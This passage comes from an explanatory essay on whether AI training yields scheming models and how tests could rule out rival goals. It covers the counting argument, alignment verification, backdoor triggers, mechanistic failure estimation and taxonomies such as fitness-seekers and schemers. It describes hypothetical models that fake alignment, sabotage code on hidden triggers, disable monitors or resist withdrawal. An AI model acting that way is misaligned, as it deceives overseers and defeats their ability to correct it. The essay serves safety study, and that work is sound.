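Even typical random networks did far better than chance, so the architecture accounts for a good deal of generalisation. But training also favoured some settings for reasons other than volume, especially when data were scarce. We can't tell from these experiments how large that effect is in a language model, which has far more data but also far more parameters, each with many possible values. Language models may also have seen few examples of the situations that matter most for their goals, such as a real chance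 to escape oversight. If the pattern in the table carries over, volumes would be least reliable in those situations.

Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that it fails for one kind of wide network and holds for one kind of deep network. These networks multiply several matrices together to reconstruct an unknown matrix from partial measurements. In the experiments, the network had to reconstruct a matrix with 25 entries from 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Many matrices fit such measurements, but the correct one had rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

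If the matrices in the product are very wide, a random product looks like a table of independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. As the width grows, Guess and Check therefore becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. Gradient descent still succeeds, which an earlier theorem proves for products of two matrices. Increasing the depth helps Guess and Check, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. Nearly every product that fits the data then has the right form, and the chance of failure is at most a constant divided by the depth.

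The theorem about width covers only activation functions with a certain symmetry, which ReLU lacks. The theorem about depth requires a network with no activation function and an unknown matrix of rank one. A language model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 is both wide and deep but satisfies neither theorem's assumptions. Still, the results show that the volume hypothesis isn't a general law of neural networks, so anyone who relies on it for a particular architecture needs evidence about that architecture.

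### The counting argument for scheming

The difference between counting possibilities and weighing them is central to a dispute about schemers, systems that behave well in order to gain power later. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument as follows. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, such as doing the task or getting reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. This is because nearly all long-term goals give it a reason to behave well for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

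Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version, because training might favour one kind of system over the other. He gives the example of a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, where a person who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant. He gives more weight to a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should assign that outcome substantial probability unless we find a reason why training would avoid it.

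Belrose and Pope reply with a parody, an argument of the same form whose conclusion is plainly false. Their example is a network that learns to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, functions from pairs to sums. A training set of 992 problems still leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit it perfectly. Almost all of these do no better than random guessing on the other problems, getting about one in 19,999 right. If every function were equally likely, a network would practically never learn to add. But networks trained on these 992 problems do generalise to new ones.

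Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't use the number of possibilities to infer what training is likely to produce. They think the looser version of the argument fails too, since there also seem to be many ways for a network to memorise its training data and do badly on other data.

Hubinger replied that the parody is wrong to count functions. Training chooses parameter settings, and many settings can give the same function, so we should count settings or programs. He gave the example of points that lie on a line. A program for the line is short, and every way of filling the unused space gives another program for the same line. The line therefore has many programs, even though it is only one function and countless others memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

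We can estimate this roughly for addition. Suppose a network has a million 16-bit parameters, or 16 million bits, and fixing 5,000 of those bits is enough to make it add correctly. Then at least one setting in 2^5,000 adds correctly. Memorising 992 arbitrary sums takes about 14.3 bits per sum, or 14,200 bits in total, so about one setting in 2^14,200 memorises them, whatever it does on other problems. In this idealised case, settings that add outnumber settings that memorise by about 2^9,200 to 1, even though nearly all the functions that fit the data are bad.

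Belrose replied that the point of the parody was to reject equal weights for functions, and that programs of varying length are a poor model of a network with a fixed size. Hubinger said that the reasoning works equally well with a fixed size. Both can be right, because the parody refutes counting arguments over functions, and a count of parameter settings would avoid that problem. But nobody has made such a count for schemers and honest systems, and Hubinger says that he has no airtight argument and now expects to learn more from experiments.

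Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are two aspects of the same idea. A program that contains the words "the goal is" and then reads whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that spells out "the goal is helpfulness". The random bits would determine the goal, and most of the goals they could produce are bad. So the large number of possible goals is itself a reason why an unspecified goal takes few bits.

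Byrnes also points out that a network that memorises has to store the training answers, but a capable schemer can work out what training rewards, whatever its final goal. This makes the parody a weaker parallel for systems that can already plan and understand their situation. Byrnes accepts that most networks lack these abilities, and that the argument has little force for them.

### How much of the parody fits in a network

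A network with a million 16-bit parameters has at most 2^16,000,000 settings, so it can represent at most about 10^4,800,000 functions. The parody has 10^430,100,828 functions, so the network can represent fewer than one in 10^425,000,000 of them.

At 14.3 bits per sum, 16 million bits can hold arbitrary answers to at most about 1.1 million problems, or 1.1% of the total. The network's other answers must follow a pattern that takes fewer bits to describe. This undermines the premise that a network that fits the training data could do almost anything on new problems.

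But the network could learn a wrong pattern, such as storing the 992 training problems with their sums and answering zero to everything else. Each problem takes about 27 bits to identify and 14 bits for its sum, so the list needs only about 41,000 bits. A huge number of other wrong patterns would fit too, and the experiments with poisoned networks show that real networks can learn such behaviour. The limit on representable functions therefore doesn't explain why ordinary training finds addition. We still need a reason why addition gets more weight, such as simplicity bias or a preference of gradient descent.

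The limit also doesn't exclude many schemers. If a concept pointer takes about 50 bits, each of the 2^50 one-concept goals would easily fit under a limit of 16 million bits, provided the network had the concepts. Most of the parody's functions are too complicated for a network to represent, while the goals in the counting argument can be short. That makes the two arguments less alike, but it doesn't give the goals any particular probability.

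### What happens when the goals have weights

Even after we give each goal a probability, the number of goals still matters because we have to add the probabilities up. Suppose, as before, that 2^40 of the 2^50 one-concept goals would lead a capable system to behave well only to serve some other end. If each has a probability of 2^−50, their combined probability is 2^−10. If only one of the 2^50 is the intended goal, and it has the same probability as each of the others, the system is 2^40 times as likely to have one of these scheming goals as the intended one.

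Now suppose that a schemer also needs 60 bits of machinery for deciding when to behave well, which an honest system could leave free. The schemers' combined probability falls to 2^−70, making the intended goal about a million (2^20) times as likely as all of them together. This result depends entirely on the 60-bit figure. If Byrnes is right that a capable system needs general planning anyway, the machinery might require almost no extra bits, but if scheming needs specialised reasoning, it could require thousands. No measurement of local volume is nearly precise enough to settle this, since the error for Pythia alone could be millions of bits.

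The equal weights of 2^−50 are also an assumption. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares the choice of weights to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is long depends on how the chord is drawn. A reader objected that friendly goals would get a tiny share of the probability under almost any reasonable weighting, unless we built in specific information to favour them. The author replied that this is another counting argument, over weightings instead of goals, and added that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs because they are useful.

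The biological example seems partly right, since training is a selection process and developers put a great deal of specific information into it. However, selection favours only what affects the score. Animals evolved legs because legs helped them survive, but training can't favour an honest system over a schemer when both get the same reward. The author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, which gets weaker the less the count resembles how training works.

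Belrose and Pope go further, putting the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Defeating one argument for scheming isn't enough to support such a low figure, so the estimate depends on their other reasons. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour a lot in response to subtle cues. This reason is promising, but a cue can be subtle in the text and still change the model's internal activity a lot. Models already respond very differently to prompts that differ by one word, such as "not". Another, less promising reason is that networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. This reason is weaker for models that reason in text, because written steps give them much more depth.

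### From behaviours to goals

Even perfect volume estimates would give only the probability of a behaviour on chosen inputs. Suppose we measure the local volume of a coding assistant on ordinary programming tasks. The region would include any nearby network that writes the same code on those tasks, even one that sabotages code in other situations. It would leave out a network with the same goal but a different programming style. So the region's volume isn't the probability of the assistant's goal, and may not be close to it.

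To find the probability of a goal, we would have to add up the probabilities of every parameter setting that fits the training data and gives the network that goal. We might be able to estimate this for the warehouse robot. We could draw random parameter settings for a very small network until we had many networks that fetched the right box in training, and then offer each one a choice between a red box, a heavy box, a square box and the box nearest the door. The share of networks that chose each box would estimate the probability of the corresponding goal under Guess and Check. If we also trained many networks with gradient descent from different random starts and gave them the same choice, we could see how much gradient descent changed the shares.

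Nobody could draw enough random parameters to find a single working language model, even if the estimate for Pythia is too low by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude. Training many models is possible, though expensive, and would measure what training produces without any assumption about volumes. But we would still need inputs on which the rival goals lead to different behaviour. A training-gaming model behaves like the intended one on every input it classifies as training, so we would need a way to recognise such models before we could count them correctly.

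## How many tests elimination would take

If every test ruled out half of the remaining goals, 50 tests would reduce 2^50 goals to one. Whether such tests exist depends on how the rivals differ from the intended goal. In a favourable case, two well-designed tests rule out infinitely many rivals. In the worst case, each test rules out a single rival, and eliminating them all would take far more tests than anyone could run.

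### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest test that would show whether a robot's goal matches the human tester's. They compare it to a driving test, because the tester could put the same questions to any robot. They call a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward function, and approximately aligned, to within ε, if its policy earns at most ε less than the best policy would from every starting state.

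They assume the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under its own reward function. They also assume this function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. The tester then only has to find out whether the robot's weights lie in the right region.

Inequalities like those Ng and Russell used to describe the rewards consistent with a policy define the region. In each state, the robot's weights must give every best move a higher expected total reward than every worse move. The weights that satisfy all these conditions make up the region, which has flat sides and is called the aligned reward polytope.

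Ng and Russell's set is nearly the same region, but it includes the boundaries and the all-zero reward. A robot with weights on a boundary scores a good move and a bad one equally, so it might take either. Brown and colleagues therefore require the good moves to score strictly higher. Any optimal policy for a robot that meets this requirement uses only moves the tester also considers best.

If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can only report its reward in particular states, the tester needs at most one question per feature and can then solve for the weights. The tester can also ask which of two routes the robot prefers, and each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane.

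One of their examples is a small grid with a green goal worth 50 points, white cells worth −1 each and blue water worth −50. Two questions about routes are enough to verify any rational robot whose reward depends only on these three colours. The first checks whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white cells, and the second whether it prefers crossing white cells to crossing water. Together, the two questions rule out infinitely many sets of reward weights.

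Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulator, where each question compares two paths for a car. A simulated person with a hidden reward function answered up to 100 questions. The researchers then removed duplicates, questions where the two paths were almost equally good, and questions whose answers followed from the others. The best tests predicted with 100% accuracy which reward functions would agree with the hidden one on a much larger pool of comparisons, and one needed only six questions.

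In a pilot study where the researchers supplied the human preferences themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would score around 50%, because they had tried to make about half of the reward functions aligned. The labels were also rough, because the researchers called a reward function aligned if the driving looked reasonable on its best path. That doesn't show how the car would behave in situations a sensible driver rarely gets into. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence that short tests work when nobody can write down the intended goal.

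### Two environments for every building

Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can verify approximate alignment without any list of features. The tester must be able to build artificial environments and see the robot's whole policy in each.

Suppose we rescale the tester's rewards for the ten-room robot so that the worst room earns 0 and the best earns 1. In each of the other eight rooms, both environments offer the same two moves. The robot can stay there for ever, or it can gamble, moving to the best room with probability α or the worst with probability 1 − α, and then stay for ever in the room it reaches.

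For a room that earns 0.6, α is 0.59 in the first environment, so the robot should stay, and 0.61 in the second, so it should gamble. A robot that stays in the first and gambles in the second must assign the room a value between 0.59 and 0.61 on the same scale. If it makes the right choices in all eight rooms, its reward function is within 0.01 of the tester's everywhere.

If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, an error of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.1. The robot might undervalue the tester's best policy by 0.1 and overvalue its own by 0.1, so the policy it chooses could score up to 0.2 less on the tester's goal than the best policy would, out of a highest possible total of 10. This holds in any building with the same ten rooms, however the corridors connect them.

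Identifying an unknown reward function takes more work than verifying a candidate. Brown and colleagues cite an identification method for which the number of environments grows with the logarithms of the number of states and the precision. Two environments are enough for verification because the tester already has a candidate reward function and only has to check just below and just above each value.

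The proof has a gap. It rescales the robot's rewards to run from 0 to 1, which is impossible if they are all equal. A robot that is indifferent between all ten rooms could make every choice correctly, since any choice is optimal for it, and then do anything in the next building. The tester could close this gap by having the robot list every move it considers optimal.

### What fails without the assumptions

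The tester can generalise from one room to another only if the robot is rational. Otherwise, right moves in nine rooms are no evidence about the tenth, and even in a room the tester has checked, the robot may act differently next time. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can make exact alignment certain. Their proof uses a robot that moves at random. With four possible moves and one right answer per question, this robot has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing ten questions. A robot that rarely makes a wrong move, like the coding assistant that sabotages one job in a million, is much harder to catch.

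The polytope also depends on having the right features. Suppose the robot on the grid cares about staying out of sight of a camera, and every route in the two questions is in full view. It would answer both correctly, then behave differently once it found a blind spot. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complicated as necessary, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's feedback and ask for more. That would help if the robot lacked a feature, but it wouldn't reveal one that only the robot has. The test with two environments avoids features, but the robot and the tester still have to share a set of states, so the theorem doesn't cover a building with an eleventh room.

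Truthfulness is the hardest assumption to defend. A training-gaming robot could work out which route the tester prefers and name that one. Watching what it does instead of asking it wouldn't necessarily help, because the artificial environments would be easy to recognise, since few ordinary jobs involve choosing between staying in a room for ever and gambling on another. Assuming the robot is rational doesn't rule out this deception either, because the theorem leaves out anything the robot might gain later by passing the test.

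The two-environment result also counts a whole policy as one answer. For the ten-room robot, this means 16 choices. For the language model with 8 billion parameters, it would mean a choice for each of more than 10^5,301,030 contexts in each of the two environments.

If testers can see only some of the moves, they have to choose where to look. Brown and colleagues compared several methods on random grids, using robots with randomly chosen reward functions. No misaligned robot passed the tests that used its reward weights or its preferences between routes. Tests that used its moves along a few informative routes were almost as accurate. Checking moves only in the states that define the sides of the polytope took fewer questions but let more misaligned robots pass. A simpler method, checking every state where a wrong move would lose a lot of reward, needed more questions as the grid grew, even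 when the reward function was no more complicated.

### Listing every rival

Some classes are small enough to search completely. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents the first program that lists every near-optimal tree for real datasets. A tree's score is its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, or endpoint, and the program keeps every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. These trees form a version space that allows some disagreement with the data.

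With ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9.3 × 10^20 trees, which gives a bit count of about 70. The program can skip most of them. If the best tree scores 0.30 and the tolerance is 15%, the limit is 0.345. Suppose a partly built tree has four leaves, each with a penalty of 0.005, and its finished branches already misclassify 33% of the examples. Every completion of this tree would score at least 0.35, which is over the limit, so the program can discard them all at once.

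The remaining set can still be too large to fit in memory. Xin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, where a tolerance of 15% and a penalty of 0.005 leave 10^12 trees. They can still draw random samples from such a set. A sample shows what most near-optimal trees predict, but it would probably miss a type of tree that makes up only a billionth of the set.

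*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a search that is up to a hundred times faster and lists the best trees first. At each question, the program combines a sorted list of left branches with a sorted list of right branches. If the two best left branches score 0.10 and 0.40 and the two best right branches score 0.10 and 0.32, adding their scores gives 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50 for the best combinations. The program computes each combination only when needed, so a user can stop after the best thousand trees. Stopping early is useful for choosing a good tree, but an argument by elimination has to cover the whole set, because the correct rule may not fit the data best. Arslan and colleagues note that even ten features and four questions in a row can leave more than 10^12 near-optimal trees.

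A complete list therefore becomes impractical at about a trillion rivals, although identifying one of them takes only 40 bits. An investigator who had the list could search for inputs that divide the remaining trees most evenly, and 40 perfectly even splits would leave one tree.

The search reaches its practical limit much sooner for networks than for trees. Searching trees is fast because further questions can't undo the errors of a finished branch. In a network, changing one parameter can change the output for every input, so few errors are certain to remain while other parameters are still unset. Szymanski and colleagues checked every setting of networks with 12 parameters, but doing the same for a network with 8 billion parameters is infeasible.

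### Rivals that differ on one input

The teaching dimension of a hypothesis is the smallest number of examples, given with their correct answers, needed to rule out every other hypothesis in the class. Here the hypothesis is the intended goal and each example is a test, so the teaching dimension is the number of tests needed by a tester who always chooses the best ones.

Elimination can take fewer tests than the number of halvings. Suppose a robot lifts boxes up to a weight limit, a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 100. Finding the limit can take seven tests, but confirming that it is 40 takes only two, which check that the robot lifts 40 kilograms and refuses 41.

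The teaching dimension can also be far larger. Suppose each rival behaves as intended except on its own ten-token input, where it sabotages the code. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000^10 such inputs and therefore about 2^176, or 10^53, rivals. No test splits the class in half, because at most one rival misbehaves on any given input. If the model behaves well on that input, the test rules out only that rival. Ruling out all of them would therefore take about 10^53 tests, or about 3 × 10^33 years at a trillion tests a second.

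| Rivals to the intended goal | Bit count | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Other weight limits from 1 to 100 kg | 6.6 | 2 |
| Sabotage on one input of 1 token | 17.6 | 200,000 |
| Sabotage on one input of 2 tokens | 35.2 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Sabotage on one input of 3 tokens | 52.8 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Sabotage on one input of 10 tokens | 176 | 10^53 |

At a million tests a second, testing every two-token input would take 11 hours, and testing every three-token input would take more than 250 years. Longer tests help somewhat if the trigger works anywhere in a text. A context of one million tokens contains 999,991 overlapping sequences of ten tokens, but checking every ten-token trigger would still take about 10^47 contexts. If the model is one of these rivals, though, a single test on the right input proves it.

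Neither the parameter limit nor the description-length limit excludes these rivals. Storing a ten-token trigger takes 176 bits, hardly more than the 150 bits for a goal with three concepts.

There are fewer possible triggers made of familiar concepts than random ones, and training is more likely to produce them. If there are 10,000 basic concepts and one text is enough to test each combination of three, there are at most 10^12 combinations, and testing them all would take about 12 days at a million tests a second. This assumes that testers know all the concepts and that the trigger doesn't also depend on whether the model detects a test.

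Testers can use the model's responses to look for suspicious inputs rather than searching blindly. However, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that efficient testing cannot find some hidden behaviours.

### What a million clean tests show

Testers usually draw inputs at random and count the failures. A model that fails at a rate *p* passes *N* independent tests with a probability of about e^(−*pN*), the same formula as for a bad goal surviving random examples. This probability falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3, so a million tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on at most about 3 in a million inputs drawn from the same distribution. Showing that it fails on at most one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

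Even at a rate of 3 failures per million requests, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could have 300 failures daily. Random testing is also a poor way to find a single trigger. Finding one particular ten-token input with 95% probability would take about three times as many random tests as there are possible ten-token inputs, because many tests would repeat earlier ones.

The result also doesn't apply to a different distribution. Suppose a model fails every time it has a real opportunity to disable its monitors. If one test in a million includes such an opportunity, a million tests will include none 37% of the time. If one request in a hundred includes one after release, the model will fail on 1% of requests, more than 3,000 times the limit that the clean tests seemed to establish.

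### Estimating failures without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is trying to use a network's parameters, instead of samples, to estimate how often it fails. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold together. If each condition has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Seeing it once would take about 10^18 random tests, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about 3 million. This method works only if the conditions are independent, which someone has to establish from the structure of the network.

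ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0 over all inputs of *n* bits, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2^*n*, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs with the rest. It would estimate 1 only if it had an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

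ARC conjectures that every network has such an explanation, at most about as long as the network, and that a mechanistic method given this explanation can do as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and it expects many explanations to be too complicated for people to understand. It hopes that another program could build up the explanation during training, using roughly as much computation as the training.

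ARC showed that a mechanistic method can beat sampling for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The weights are random and the inputs come from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network.

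For a single ReLU unit whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a short calculation gives an average output of about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take around 21,000 inputs for a typical error of 1%. In a larger network, the inputs to later layers are only approximately normal, so Wu and colleagues describe the activity in each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. Including higher orders makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation.

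Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method reduces the computation needed for sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers, the best versions were 10 to 100 times more efficient, and with eight, the version that used fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

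The method had a larger advantage for rare events. The researchers changed the final units so that each produced 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, the method estimated some probabilities around two in a million with less than 30% error, while sampling could only usefully estimate probabilities 100 times higher. Random testing would need about 1.7 million runs without a failure to show that a failure rate was below about two in a million. However, the method's accuracy is an average over random networks, so its estimate for any particular network could be wrong.

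ARC has also developed methods that compete with sampling at estimating averages of random products. One such problem, which it had described in 2025, is to estimate what share of directions lies on the correct side of each of many random planes. The share of reward weights still possible after a series of preference questions is the same kind of quantity, although a good tester wouldn't choose the questions at random.

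ARC says its methods for MLPs break down as the number of layers grows, and it set up a public contest to improve them. In the first phase, which used networks 32 layers deep and 256 units wide, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers chose networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide to make methods based on cumulants more competitive. The paper's comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current programs often take longer to run than sampling.

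The larger obstacle is that the method works only for random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. Using the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

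ARC expects that if it could extend the method to advanced models, it could catch a model that only pretends to be aligned, even if the model behaves well on every training input. That would address training-gaming in a way that more test questions can't. The method would need a reliable way to classify outputs as harmful. It would also need either a formula for the inputs or a way to work without one, since no formula describes what people type into a language model. Very rare triggers would still be difficult to detect. For the rival with one ten-token trigger, the correct failure rate on random ten-token inputs is 10^−53, so an estimate accurate to one part in a billion would look the same as for a network with no trigger.

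## Goals missing from the list

The numerical bounds are all too loose for anyone to test a language model's possible goals one by one, so researchers usually sort the goals into kinds. They then ask which kinds training is likely to produce and how to tell them apart. A list of kinds is short enough to work through, but an argument by elimination works only if the list is also complete.

### Sorting goals by how they survive training

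One such list comes from the behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025. In this model, a network is a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a cleaning robot reach for rubbish when some is nearby. A pattern's influence is how much the network's actions would change without it. Training increases the influence of patterns whose actions earn reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the network estimates are likely to lead to a particular outcome.

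To predict which motivations survive, we draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the coding agent rewarded by tests and a scoring model, the agent's actions affect the test results and the score, both of these affect reward, and reward affects how much influence a motivation has after training. That influence affects long-term power, which affects what the agent could do. We then find a motivation's target on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase the motivation's own influence.

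Three families of motivation do this as well as possible. Fitness-seekers aim at influence itself or at something just before it on the graph, such as reward. Schemers aim at something after influence, such as power, and seek influence as a means to it. Optimal mixtures are collections of narrow habits that combine several targets from earlier in the graph in whatever proportions earn the most reward.

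If the rewards contain mistakes, the intended goal earns less reward than these three families do. It remains possible because the model also includes how readily training produces each motivation in the first place, which depends on simplicity, speed and what the network learned in pretraining.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay on the same model, describes the three families as central but not exhaustive. For example, an agent could want a certain pattern of activity inside itself because training happened to link that activity to reward, a little like how evolution linked human pleasure to things that helped our ancestors survive. This agent doesn't fit neatly into any family, because the activity neither causes its influence nor results from it.

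In one sense, the third family could cover everything, because the model defines motivations so broadly that we can describe any network as wanting, in each situation, to do exactly what it does there. Every network that earns the maximum reward then counts as an optimal mixture. But two such mixtures can behave identically in training and completely differently afterwards, so the family is too varied to rule out with a single test.

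Redwood Research distinguishes fitness-seekers that want the highest reward for a whole episode, those that want the highest return on each action, and those that want to stay in use regardless of reward. The return on an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later ones counting for less. Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode. If that reward counts equally for every action, the first two types behave the same way in training. The second type might still be safer, since it is hard to seize control of anything with one action.

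A test that detects one of these goals can miss another. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting. An agent that wants reward should set its reward to the maximum, provided it trusts the offer. An agent that wants to stay in use should decline, because accepting might lead the developers to withdraw it. If the list contained only "wants reward", the developers might see the model decline and conclude that they had ruled out the whole family of goals. Redwood Research warns that training against the agents these tests catch could produce agents that the tests miss.

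### A list with a catch-all

Another list, in *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), includes a catch-all hypothesis that the true goal is something not on the list. *AI Goals Forecast* considers a fictional system from the scenario *AI 2027* that can do the work of human research engineers ten times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario with others, estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in the system's behaviour.

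| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in the developers' written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the specification differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with reward in training, or are useful for most goals, such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
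| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to at least 250%, because several kinds of goal can feature prominently at once. All three authors also thought it at least 80% likely that the system would pursue different goals in different circumstances.

The forecast gives some examples of its catch-all category, "other goals". The system might take its goals from science fiction about AI, or reach them by moral reasoning, as some people adopt an ideology. It might also have whatever goal is simplest, as long as that goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. This last kind of system would be a schemer, so the forecast's catch-all includes part of a central family in the behavioral selection model. The lists differ because the behavioral selection model sorts goals by their relation to reward, while the forecast sorts them mostly by where they come from.

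The AI 2027 team don't think they can name the exact goal. They had to pick one for the scenario, so they wrote that the AI comes to value generally useful things, such as power, for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalls giving this choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% and says any specific goal would be unlikely. The list began when the team asked what goals the AI would have, realised they didn't know, and wrote down the possibilities.

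Lifland would like to see a more systematic forecast that starts from a specific training process, identifies which goals could plausibly come out of it, and simulates how each round of training and testing changes them. But he doubts that it would be useful without a good way to estimate how likely misalignment is at each step and how much each measure reduces that likelihood. We would need the same information to put a sensible probability on the catch-all.

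We might be able to shrink the catch-all by showing that goals come only from a limited source. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described one such theory, the persona selection model. Language models learn in pretraining to imitate many sorts of people and characters. According to the theory, later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If all of a model's goals belonged to such characters, we could consider only goals that a human-like character might have.

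However, Anthropic is unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. The network might have goals of its own that belong to no character, or one character might only be playing the part of the assistant. A simple mechanism for switching characters could also act like a goal. For example, the mechanism might learn to choose whichever character keeps the user talking, even if no character wants that. Anthropic adds that these possibilities aren't exhaustive either.

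One of its experiments suggests that the assistant's preferences can affect text the assistant isn't writing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. In many variants of the experiment, the pretrained version typically gave the two results about equal chances. Anthropic doesn't think such observations settle where the preferences reside.

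### What the catch-all does to the arithmetic

Suppose we give a coding assistant's intended goal a probability of 60%, all the listed rivals together 30%, and the catch-all 10%. We find a test that an assistant with the intended goal would certainly pass and one with any listed rival would certainly fail. The assistant passes, so the listed rivals drop to zero. If we had left out the catch-all, the intended goal would now be certain. With the catch-all included, its probability is

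0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1*q*),

where *q* is the probability that an assistant with an unlisted goal would pass.

| Chance that an unlisted goal passes (*q*) | Intended goal after the test | Catch-all after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The probability of the intended goal after the same successful test can therefore be anywhere between 86% and 100%. If *q* is above 2/3, passing the test makes the catch-all more likely, because some of the probability that the listed rivals lost shifts to it.

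How much more tests help depends on why *q* is 0.5. Suppose every unlisted goal has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. After the assistant passes ten tests, the intended goal's probability reaches 99.98%. But *q* would also be 0.5 if half of the catch-all's probability belonged to goals that always pass and half to goals that always fail. The intended goal's probability would then stay at 92.3% however many more tests the assistant passed. Training-gaming goals could be among those that always pass.

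The result also depends on the starting probability of the catch-all. If the intended goal began at 30%, the listed rivals at 20% and the catch-all at 50%, the same test could leave the intended goal at only 37.5%.

Any particular value of *q* is hard to defend. We can work out how an assistant that wants reward would respond to an honest test, because we know what it wants. We can't do this for an unlisted goal because we have no description of it. We can only guess at an average over goals that nobody has thought of, and the 10% we started with is also a guess.

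### Unconceived alternatives

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists usually have good reason to suspect that something is missing from their lists of possible theories. At each stage in the history of mechanics, from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present, the evidence for the accepted theory also strongly supported the later theories that would replace it, which scientists hadn't yet thought of. Stanford claims that this has happened repeatedly in virtually every field, so there are probably alternatives to today's theories that no one has thought of either.

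Stanford's argument requires only rivals that fit the evidence available now. Later evidence might rule them out, but by then there may be other unconceived rivals. He doesn't need rivals that no evidence could ever distinguish. He thinks philosophers have found few convincing examples of those, and he dismisses general recipes for making them, such as supposing that a powerful being is deceiving us, because they would cast doubt on every belief equally.

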